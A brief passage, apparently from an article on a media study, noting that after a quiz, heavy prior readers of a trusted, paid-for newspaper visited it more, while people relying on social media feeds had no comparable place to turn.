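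These participants also had a newspaper they already trusted, and most of them paid for it. The extra visits came from people who had read it heavily before the quiz, while light readers did not visit more. Someone who gets news only from a social media feed would have the same reason to worry after the quiz, but no obvious place to go instead.
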